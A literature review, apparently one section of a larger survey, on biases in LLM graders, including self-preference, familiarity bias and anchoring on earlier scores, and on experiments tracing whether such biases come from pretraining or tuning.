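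*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also argues against the perplexity account. Graders scored selections that they or other models had made, in a design that removed each model's writing style. Self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each grader. This is evidence against the perplexity account only if a model finds its own selections more predictable than other models' selections, which is less certain than it is for its own prose. Telling a grader that a selection was its own or another model's did change the scores, whether or not the label was true.

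### Exposure or prediction?

A language-model version of Zajonc's experiment would vary how often a text appears in the model's training data and then ask the model to grade it. None of these studies did that, but two used closer proxies for exposure than perplexity.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, which predict the answers people prefer. It compared each model's scores for single words with how common those words are in English. All ten gave higher scores to more common words with a prompt about the "best" thing, and seven still did with a prompt about the "worst" thing. Positive words are more common in print, as Zajonc found, but the effect remained after controlling for how positive each word was. The study compares this to the mere exposure effect and suggests that the preference comes from the pretrained model on which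 a reward model is built.

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) studied OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public, and counted how often each person, place or thing appeared in that data. The models' judgments of popularity followed these counts more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia. This shows that exposure affects a model's judgments. But frequent mention is good evidence of popularity, so relying on it is sensible, and a model can judge something to be popular without liking it.

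Wataoka and colleagues suggest that text with high perplexity probably comes from a field that was rare in the model's training data. If so, the grader may be marking down text it can't interpret well. That would be a lack of competence and would have little in common with the liking that Zajonc measured. It should fade as models learn more.

If pretraining alone creates a preference for predictable text, base models should already have it. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. The models at each stage wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers measured the probability each judge gave to "A" or "B" as the better story. They presented each pair in both orders and controlled for length.

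The OLMo-2 base model slightly preferred predictable stories. In an average pair, one story had about 1.5 times the perplexity of the other, and this difference shifted the model's choice toward the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points. The Zephyr base model showed no such preference. Both models had learned to predict text, so this training evidently doesn't guarantee a strong preference for predictable text. The study had no human ratings, so even OLMo-2's small preference might reflect the stories' quality rather than their predictability.

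Post-training made the models' stories more predictable but hardly changed which stories they preferred as judges. None of the trained judges shifted toward predictable stories by as much as one point, although with only ten writing prompts, Nik Khah and Bahreini can't rule out a shift of up to 2.7 points on an average pair. One trained judge, an intermediate version of Zephyr, strongly preferred the less predictable text when asked which was "more creative". It chose a story's words in random order over the story itself 87% of the time.

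Model graders may also have learned this preference from people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that human raters favour answers a base model considers likely, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned perfectly from these raters would learn the same preference, so post-training would have passed on a human bias. This would also complicate the usual comparison between graders and human raters. If the raters prefer familiar text, a grader that matches their scores shares their bias.

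### Remedies

Stureborg and colleagues recommend fixes for several faults in graders, such as asking for only one score at a time so that one score doesn't influence the next. They offer none for familiarity bias. Wataoka and colleagues propose combining several graders and giving less weight to any grader for which the answer is highly predictable, but they didn't test this.

Pombal and colleagues tested a simpler combination, a majority vote among five graders from different families. On the instruction-following test, it reduced but did not eliminate self-preference, and it did not lower accuracy. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with little reasoning and 1.60 with a lot, a difference well within the margin of error. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced panel and one in which one grader shared a family with one of the candidates.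 They recommend recording how predictable each answer is to each grader, as a warning sign.

Hiding who wrote an answer does little to reduce self-preference, since graders in most of these studies showed it without being told the author. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found self-preference when the author was hidden, and revealing the author reduced it by about 8%. Removing the list of grading criteria didn't weaken self-preference.

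Park and colleagues trained a reward model on examples designed to counter several biases. Its accuracy on a general benchmark rose from 85.8% to 89.8%, but it did worse on their test of familiar-knowledge bias.

Most of these remedies were designed to reduce self-preference, and their effect on familiarity bias is unknown. A majority vote, for example, may cancel out each grader's preference for text from its own model family but not a preference for predictable prose that all the graders share. Researchers could test this by repeating the SummEval comparison with and without a remedy and checking whether the graders' scores still follow perplexity more closely than the experts' scores do.

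## Earlier scores as anchors for model graders

A model grader's context often contains earlier scores as well as the text to be graded. Some are scores the grader gave earlier in the same reply, when it has to rate several qualities, and others come from a previous round of grading. Either kind can act as an anchor, but an earlier score usually contains some information about the text, so following it isn't always a mistake.

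### Several scores in one reply

In the 2024 experiments by Stureborg and colleagues, GPT-4 scored news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single reply. Consistency means that the facts in the summary match the article, so a badly organised summary can still be consistent. GPT-4's consistency scores closely followed its coherence scores, with a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts' scores.

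This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with anything. The study gives no correlation for scores that GPT-4 produced in separate replies. A grader that judged a summary good overall might rate all its qualities highly even without seeing its earlier scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and it is common in people who mark essays.

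A second test moved coherence to different places in the list. The rank correlation between GPT-3.5's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when the model scored coherence first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when last. The effect of a general impression of the summary should not depend on the order of the scores, so the decline looks more like anchoring. But it is small and not quite steady, and the study reports no margins of error.

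*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of scoring order on six open models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The models scored short stories for six qualities and news summaries for four, and the researchers rotated each quality through every position in the list. Position significantly affected the score in 58 of 60 tests. The average gap between a quality's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the texts, and the largest single gap was 0.80. These shifts could come from the scores that precede each quality or from position itself, since a model might give lower scores to whatever it scores last.

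Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested how much of the halo depends on scoring several skills together. Six inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, marked Portuguese school essays for five skills, both in a single reply and in a separate call for each skill. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove what the essay, the grader and the skill could predict about each score, then measured how strongly the remainders correlated across skills. The median correlation was 0.31 with a single reply and 0.16 with separate calls, and the correlation was lower with separate calls in five of the six models.

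Anchoring can't explain the 0.16 that remained with separate calls, because those calls contained no earlier scores. It could explain the rest, but putting five definitions in one prompt may also blur the differences between them.

Human markers show a halo effect too, and it may be at least as strong. Sunkavalli compared 11 models with trained people who had marked the same English essays trait by trait. On one set of essays, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human markers, with a median of 0.19 for the models. On another, they were 0.53 and 0.59, with a median of 0.37. An earlier comparison had suggested that the effect was stronger in models, but it used different essays for people and models, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. Still, these figures give little reason to think that models are generally far worse than people at keeping scores independent, despite the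 gap between 0.979 and 0.315.

### A low score from an earlier draft

In August 2026, Kapetanovic and colleagues published a much larger experiment on scores that come from outside the reply. It imitates a revision loop with a pass mark of 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight graders then scored them under three conditions:

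- The prompt contained no information about earlier attempts.
- The prompt included a notice that the text was a revision.
- The prompt included the notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which software had picked at random between 0 and 3.99.

The text itself never changed. The prior scores were all below 4 because an accepted text would not come back for revision. Each grader scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). Of the 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score.

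The table compares the third condition with the first. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the 20 texts, because repeating a call doesn't show how a grader would treat a different text.

| Grader | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
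| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores, though Llama-3.3-70B's drop was too small to matter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell the most, but its wide interval means the drop varied a lot between texts. GPT-4.1's drop was more consistent. These graders date from 2024 and 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how current models would behave.

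The drop averaged 0.047 points for code review and between 0.28 and 0.34 points for the other three kinds of text. It was largest for answers to factual questions. That is surprising if graders rely on an earlier score mainly when they can't assess the text themselves, because a grader can often check a factual answer against what it learned in training.

Some texts scored close to 5 without any metadata, which left little room for a rise. But this doesn't explain the whole effect, because scores still fell by 0.227 on average in the 60 combinations of grader and text where the average started between 3.0 and 4.5.

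A bigger problem is that the earlier scores were all low, so a grader that marked down every resubmitted text, whatever its earlier score, would produce the same table.

### The notice or the number

Kapetanovic and colleagues examined this with GPT-4.1 and one creative-writing text on which the effect was strong. The average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice alone and 4.36 with the full metadata. They then repeated the full-metadata condition with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, and looked at the probabilities of the first digit of GPT-4.1's score. The probability of a "5" was 92.6% without metadata and close to zero with it. The probability of a "4" with the metadata was close to 100%, whichever prior score the prompt contained.

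They describe this pattern as threshold-like. Including the metadata changed the score a great deal, but the value of the earlier score made little further difference. Ordinary anchoring should produce a larger drop after an earlier score of 1.0 than after one of 3.9.

However, the first-digit probabilities can't distinguish a threshold from ordinary anchoring very well. Suppose that anchoring moved GPT-4.1's score a fixed fraction of the way from 5.00 toward each prior score. That fraction would have to be about a quarter to produce the average drop of 0.64. The score would then be about 4.0 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.7 after one of 3.9, and both begin with a 4.

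Another of their experiments shows the effect more clearly because it reports how the whole score changed with the prior score. It again used GPT-4.1, with a single summarisation text, and compared the usual prompt with two possible remedies. One was an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. The other was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

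| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Change | Rise in score per extra point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

With the usual prompt, the size of the number mattered. At 0.267 per point, a prior score of 3.9 led to a score about 0.77 higher than a prior score of 1.0 did. A simple weighted average comes close to reproducing the result. The four prior scores average 2.475, so if the grader gave them a weight of 0.267 and its own judgment the rest, the expected score is

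0.733 × 4.245 + 0.267 × 2.475 = 3.77,

and the actual average was 3.82. On this text, then, the number alone could account for the whole drop, and the threshold-like pattern doesn't hold for GPT-4.1 in general.

Step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1 follow the prior score almost twice as closely. With the warning, the size of the prior score stopped mattering, as it should, but the new score still fell by 0.457 when the metadata was present. GPT-4.1 apparently disregarded the number but still marked the text down for having been scored before. This result is better evidence of a threshold than the digit probabilities are.

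The warning also raised the score when there was no metadata to disregard. If a team added it to a revision loop, the gap between a text with metadata and the same text without it would widen slightly. The team might still conclude that the anchoring had disappeared, because the average would rise from 3.82 to 4.04, just enough for acceptance.

### Wrong labels in a compliance check

The same study tested verdicts that are labels rather than numbers. It used 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. A person had labelled each case "compliant", "drifting" or "shaft" (prohibited content). An older classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had got 219 right and 222 wrong.

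Kapetanovic and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 reconsider the 222 errors. It corrected 48 (21.62%) when the prompt contained no metadata, 51 (22.97%) with a revision notice and 25 (11.26%) when the prompt also contained the classifier's wrong label. The notice alone did not lower the correction rate here. GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's label in 65.77% of cases without metadata and 81.53% with the full metadata. The full metadata also included an attempt number, so the design doesn't quite isolate the label's effect, but it is hard to see why an attempt number would make GPT-4.1 repeat one particular mistake.

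For the 219 cases that the classifier had got right, the researchers randomly picked one of the two wrong labels and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without metadata, it switched to the wrong label given in the prompt in 17 (10.18%).

The researchers tried both remedies on these cases too.

| Prompt | Errors corrected, no metadata | Errors corrected, wrong label shown | Accuracy on the other cases, no metadata | Accuracy on the other cases, wrong label shown | Correct verdicts flipped to the label shown |
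|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 21.62% | 11.26% | 76.26% | 68.49% | 10.18% |
| Step by step | 36.94% | 22.52% | 68.04% | 62.56% | 13.42% |
| Warning | 29.73% | 22.52% | 74.43% | 74.43% | 4.29% |

The warning worked much better than it had on scores. On the cases the classifier had got right, wrong labels no longer reduced accuracy, although the 95% interval includes changes of about five percentage points in either direction. Wrong labels still prevented some corrections, but fewer than with the usual prompt. Step-by-step analysis led to more corrections overall, but it did not make GPT-4.1 clearly less susceptible to the labels, and it lowered accuracy on the cases the classifier had got right.

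The two experiments may be more consistent than they seem. In both, the warning weakened the anchor's influence. On the summarisation text, it did not remove a general tendency to mark down resubmitted work. The compliance check showed no sign of that tendency, since the revision notice alone made almost no difference, so there was less bias for the warning to leave in place. This is only a guess, because the result for scores comes from a single text.

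### Is it wrong to defer?

The prompt presented each prior score as a real evaluation and didn't tell the graders that the scores were random. A sensible person would take a real evaluation into account. Kapetanovic and colleagues point this out, and mention evidence that earlier scores can help people calibrate their own when individual ratings are noisy.

The weight of 0.267 that GPT-4.1 gave to the prior score on the summarisation text was within reason. By the Bayesian calculation used earlier for hints, that weight is right if the prior score is about 1.7 times as uncertain as the grader's own reading. The revision notice is also evidence, because a text that comes back for revision has already failed at least once.

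But the prior score was for an earlier draft, and the grader could read the new one. Somebody had presumably revised the text to fix whatever earned the low score. How much the old score should count depends on how much the text changed, and the prompt didn't include that information. A grader that gives the old score a lot of weight may keep rejecting a text after its author has fixed the problem.

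In the compliance data, deferring to the old classifier was more reasonable than the study suggests, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate on its own. With the usual prompt and no metadata, GPT-4.1 was right on 48 of the cases the classifier had got wrong and 167 of the others, or 215 out of 441. The classifier had got 219 right.

The experiment also never showed GPT-4.1 a correct label. In actual use, the classifier's label would be correct in about half of these cases, and seeing it would probably help. GPT-4.1 corrected 25 of the classifier's errors when it could see the labels, so it would need to get 190 of the other 219 cases right to match its total without labels. That is 23 more than the 167 it got right without them, which seems quite possible, because seeing the wrong labels increased its agreement with the classifier by 35 cases. The experiment shows that a wrong label makes GPT-4.1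 less accurate, but not that a grader does worse overall when it can see earlier labels.

Independent verdicts are still useful because a second opinion can catch errors only if it can differ from the first. Someone with two independent scores can also combine them afterwards with whatever weights they like.

A better test would keep the metadata layout the same and change only how the number is described. One version could call it an unrelated reference number and another a score from a reliable grader, each with both high and low numbers. Jhang's experiment on factual estimates varied the number's source in this way. Kapetanovic and colleagues call for a version with an irrelevant number, which would separate the effect of the number from that of the notice.

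### Keeping earlier scores out

Leaving old verdicts out of the prompt is the most reliable remedy for revision loops, since an earlier score can't influence a grader that never receives it. Without the metadata, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 22 percentage points more of the same texts, and GPT-4.1 corrected nearly twice as many of the classifier's errors. The software can still store the old score and use it outside the grader. If the grading task requires the earlier revision requests, listing them without a score might work, though Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test that.

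For graders that rate several qualities, Stureborg and colleagues recommend asking for only one score in each reply. Their follow-up experiment doesn't test this advice, because it measured only one quality. Sunkavalli's results partly support it, since using separate calls roughly halved the halo effect.

Separate calls don't seem to make graders much more accurate, however. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared separate calls with scoring everything together, using three current graders (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and nine sets of human-labelled texts, including essays, dialogues and medical advice. Only four of the 27 comparisons showed a clear difference in accuracy, two in each direction. Only the two that favoured scoring everything together held up after the main correction for multiple testing. Both were on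 essays by language learners, where scoring everything together was about six percentage points more accurate. Luna and Gemini were far harsher than the human raters on these essays, and scoring everything together made them a little less harsh, which may explain the gain.

The method did affect individual verdicts. Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of the items when it scored everything together, while repeating the same request on a sample of them changed 13.8%. Scoring each criterion separately cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. The extra cost is probably worthwhile for finding a text's particular strengths and weaknesses, but less so when only the overall score matters.

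A designer who keeps all the qualities in one prompt can vary their order and average the results. Xu and colleagues compared this with averaging the same number of readings in a fixed order. Varying the order significantly improved agreement with human ratings in six of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on short stories, where the correlation rose from 0.201 to 0.290. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. The method used eight readings of each summary and 12 of each story, so it takes considerably more computation than a single reading.

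Sample answers can also bring scores into the prompt. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began the study in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after they added one sample answer for a single score level to a grader's prompt and its scores for unrelated answers shifted. They then tested five models with sample answers labelled from 1 to 5. When the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give scores close to it. Part of this effect may be reasonable, because each label had its own sample answer, written to deserve that score, and a similar answer should get a similar score.

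A sample answer with full marks didn't distort the scores in this way. It changed 35% to 49% of the scores compared with a prompt without a sample, but it also gave some of the best agreement with human ratings. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that designers who include a sample answer choose one that deserves full marks.

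## Training experiments and internal analysis: where the biases come from

Researchers can investigate which stage of training gave a model a bias by comparing the model before and after a stage, or by changing the training data and measuring the bias again. They need these experiments because a finished model's answers don't reveal where the bias came from. They can also look inside a model for the components through which an irrelevant number in the prompt affects the answer.

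### Before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their tuned versions on three biases, none of them anchoring:

- The certainty effect is people's liking for a sure gain. Offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to take the first. Offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000, they tend to take the second, although the $4,000 gamble has the higher expected value both times.
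- Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. All diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, but it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent, true as that is.
- The decoy effect is a shift toward one of two products when a third appears that is clearly worse than that one.

The score is the share of trials in which the model gave the answer of interest with the trigger present, minus the share without it. For belief bias, the score is the model's accuracy on real-world arguments in which belief and logic agree, minus its accuracy on arguments with invented words.

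| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002, instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003, also preference training | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
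| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The tuned models showed much more bias than the base models, which showed almost none, though T5's increase in the certainty effect was not significant. Results on the decoy effect were mixed. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning and preference training introduce biases or amplify existing ones. The evidence on preference training is weaker because OpenAI never published exactly how its model versions differed.

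However, a base model can score zero for bias because it ignores the content of the question. In the decoy test, base GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. Similarly, a model that can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones may show no belief bias because it does equally badly on all of them. Among the GPT-3 models, the ones that reasoned more accurately also showed more belief bias.

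One result suggests that tuning can reveal a bias the base model already had. When the prompt began with a few answered questions about unrelated choices, such as whether to buy a white or a black shirt, base Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The unrelated questions only showed the model what an answer should look like. But the other base models stayed near zero even with examples, and Itzhak and colleagues did not settle where the biases come from.

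More post-training does not always mean more bias. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 showed a weaker certainty effect than text-davinci-003 (0.20 against 0.43), but it was much more susceptible to a decoy that favoured the more expensive product (0.38 against 0.00).

For choice-supportive bias, the closest evidence of this kind is about confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were worse than base models at matching their confidence to their accuracy, with or without the chat format, and they attribute this to post-training. They also found that presenting a model's answer as the user's improved this match by up to 26% and narrowed the gap between base and tuned models. Some of the confidence that post-training adds therefore seems specific to replies presented as the model's own. A base model has replies of its own in this sense only after it is trained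 to act as the assistant in a conversation.

### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (July 2025), Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky returned to the question of where the biases come from. They used two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose tuned versions were trained on different instruction datasets. OLMo was tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

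Their method, cross-tuning, trains each base model separately on each of the two datasets. If the instruction data causes the biases, two models tuned on Flan should have similar biases even if their base models differ. If pretraining causes them, two models built on OLMo should have similar biases whatever their tuning data. The researchers trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and some of the starting weights, for a total of 12 models.

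They then measured 32 biases in each model, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The 32 scores form the model's bias vector, and the distance between two vectors shows how much two models differ overall. To test a way of grouping the models, the researchers used the silhouette score. For each model it is

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The silhouette for the whole grouping is the average of s. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when the grouping explains nothing.

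| Models grouped by | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping the models by pretrained model did as well as k-means, an algorithm that finds groups without using any information about their training. The researchers concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction tuning only adjusts them.

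A replication used six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with either Tulu-2 or a set of shared chatbot conversations as the instruction data. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by pretrained model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This agrees well with the first result, but six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. The split by pretrained model would therefore score highest by chance one time in ten, so the replication could not have reached the usual standard of significance.

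### How strong the grouping is

A silhouette of 0.104 is small, meaning that two models with the same pretraining were on average only 11% closer to each other than two models with different pretraining. The instruction data also had an effect. When the researchers compared the models on thousands of separate scenarios instead of 32 averages, the silhouettes were 0.066 for the pretrained model and 0.034 for the instruction data, and both were significant.

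The scores for individual biases vary in what they follow. Each figure below is the average of three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Framing depends on the pretrained model, and all six OLMo models scored higher on it than all six T5 models. Loss aversion scores split by tuning data instead, with every model tuned on Tulu-2 scoring higher than every model tuned on Flan. This pattern may not be real, because there is about a 7% chance that at least one of 32 biases would split that cleanly by luck, and the version of OLMo that its developers had tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.02. Still, the claim that biases come from pretraining describes an average,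 and it may be false for some biases.

For anchoring, the choice of instruction data made no difference on average. The mean score was 0.115 with either dataset, while the means by pretrained model were 0.06 for OLMo and 0.17 for T5. That fits the researchers' conclusion, but the gap between OLMo and T5 is only about two standard errors. Random seeds mattered almost as much as the pretrained model. Three copies of T5 tuned on Tulu-2, differing only in seed, scored 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01, so the third alone would have suggested that T5 doesn't anchor.

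Escalation of commitment, the bias in this set closest to choice-supportive bias, hardly appeared in any combination, so the experiment gives no information about where choice-supportive bias comes from. It did not test familiarity bias.

The way the researchers tuned the models may also have made pretraining look more important. To save computing time, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The models they tuned on the original datasets only partly reproduced the biases of the developers' own versions, with correlations across biases of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. On status quo bias, for example, the developers' Flan-T5 scored 0.86, while the three new versions averaged 0.19. The amount and method of tuning evidently matter, even if switching datasets has less effect. The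 Llama 2 and Mistral models reduce this concern, because they had full tuning and still grouped by pretrained model.

### From pretraining to human text

Even if the biases come mainly from pretraining, they may not come from human text, and cross-tuning is badly suited to testing whether they do. The method explains differences between models, whereas biases inherited from human text would mostly be shared, because people wrote most of the text that both OLMo and T5 learned from. If both base models had absorbed the same degree of anchoring from that text, anchoring would add nothing to the distance between them and would not affect the grouping.

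T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture as well as training text. T5 is larger, and part of it processes the whole prompt in both directions, whereas OLMo processes each token using only that token and earlier ones. Any of these differences could produce the groups. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are much more alike in size and design, so architecture is a less likely explanation for the second set of results, but that set has only six models.

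One rival explanation, Wu, Guo and Yiu's argument that anchoring is unavoidable, assumes a causal mask in every layer. T5 has no such mask over the prompt, yet five of its six new versions showed significant anchoring, so the mask can't be necessary for the bias.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky give scores from before tuning for only three measures.

| Measure | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
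|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Of the base models' scores, only T5's 0.09 differs significantly from zero. The researchers propose that pretraining creates a latent bias, which tuning then brings out. They assume this bias rather than measure it. The idea is plausible because the base models could barely answer questions in this format. On a general knowledge exam with four options per question, they scored 28.6% and 23.0%, about what guessing would give. But the data are also consistent with pretraining leaving no bias and only affecting what a model picks up from tuning.

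The two models also moved in opposite directions on two of the three measures, which fits poorly with the idea that they inherited their biases from a shared human source. OLMo's results on belief bias may not involve belief. After tuning, it judged valid arguments about real things correctly less often, and invalid ones correctly more often. A model would show both changes if it answered "invalid" more often whenever an argument mentioned real things.

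The researchers considered the more direct test, pretraining the same model on different text, but rejected it as too expensive.

### Experiments that change the training data

No published study appears to have removed anchored or choice-supportive judgments from training text and retrained a model without them. Nor does anyone seem to have tracked these two biases across pretraining checkpoints or traced them to particular documents. However, there are training experiments on related effects, and several produced human-like behaviour without using any human writing.

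People remember the first items on a list better than those in the middle, and other researchers had suggested that language models inherit a similar preference from human text. To exclude inheritance, Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, trained small networks on lists of random integers, then tested whether they could identify which integers had been on a list. The lists had 64, 128 or 256 integers. State-space models, which are designed to keep a compressed record of a long sequence, recognised the first items most accurately. LSTMs, an older type of network, were equally accurate at all positions. Transformers got every answer right, so the task couldn't show whether their accuracy depends on position.

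Morita also found a flaw in one of the experiments behind the inheritance claim. ChatGPT had to choose from a numbered list, and it favoured the items at the top. Those items always had the lowest numbers, and low numbers are more common in text, so ChatGPT may have chosen them because of their numbers rather than their position.

*Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models on memory tasks and found separate causes for their preferences for recent and early items. The preference for recent items matched the training, some of which required models to retrieve recent information. The preference for early items appeared even when the task called for every position equally. A recurrent network, which also reads in one direction, showed this preference strongly, but T5 did not, so the architecture seems to be largely responsible. Training data matters too. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias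 in Transformers*, small transformers neglected the middle of a sequence only when their training examples favoured both the beginning and the end.

The third example is closer to judgment. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a transformer with about 10 million weights that was trained only on computer-generated arithmetic. Its vocabulary was the numbers from 0 to 300, operators such as + and =, and a few special symbols. Yet it helped predict how people choose between gambles and between earlier and later payments. This suggests that some of the structure in human decisions comes from the arithmetic of the problem, and that a model could learn that structure without learning from people. It doesn't show that the model was biased, because predicting people's choices is different from making the same choices.

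These experiments show that a network can resemble people in some respects after training on random integers, so similarity to people is poor evidence that a model inherited its biases from them. None of the experiments tested anchoring, and they don't show that large language models acquire their biases in the same way.

The best case for a numerical bias that does come from text concerns digits. Numbers in the world tend to begin with small digits. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

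log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found this skew in the text used to pretrain an OLMo model. When models gave wrong numerical answers, the first wrong digit had an even more lopsided distribution. Switching off the neurons that favoured common digits corrected some of the errors.

This shows how a pattern in text could become a bias in answers, and the skew in digits is easier to check than anchoring because anyone can count digits. Turning off neurons shows that they contribute to the errors, but it doesn't show what the model learned the errors from. Finding that out would require retraining on text with evenly distributed digits. Even if the errors did come from the text, the model would not have inherited an error of human judgment. The skew reflects real quantities such as prices and populations, so the model would have learned something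 true about numbers and applied it in the wrong place.

### Anchoring in base models

Hillary Owusu, Sarah Wiegreffe and Naomi Feldman found that base models do anchor. Their slot-machine experiment, published in June 2026 in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, was more sensitive than the two studies by Itzhak's teams, in which base models scored near zero. Its control prompts have Xs in place of the number, and it uses the probabilities of the answer options, so the base models didn't have to write an answer. The researchers also shuffled the options 20 times for each question so that a preference for the letter A, for example, would average out.

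| Model | Shift with low anchor, % of answer range | Shift with high anchor, % of answer range | Questions where both shifts went toward the anchor | Probability moved between options, low / high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11 | +13 | 93% | 20% / 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | −14 | +20 | 66% | 37% / 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −4 | +4 | 85% | 6% / 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | −6 | +2 | 58% | 15% / 16% |

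Both base models showed anchoring, so post-training can't be the only source of the bias. Base Llama's shifts were small but consistent. Even with only two answer options, its answers moved toward both anchors on 87% of questions, while the tuned Qwen model's answers moved away from the anchors in that format.

Tuning increased Qwen's average shift in both directions. In Llama, it strengthened the effect of low anchors and weakened that of high ones. The last two columns show that, in both families, the number changed the tuned model's answers more than the base model's, but less reliably toward the anchor. Tuning seems to have made the models more sensitive to the irrelevant sentence in general, and only part of that sensitivity was anchoring. Tuned models also tend to give more extreme probabilities, which would enlarge any change.

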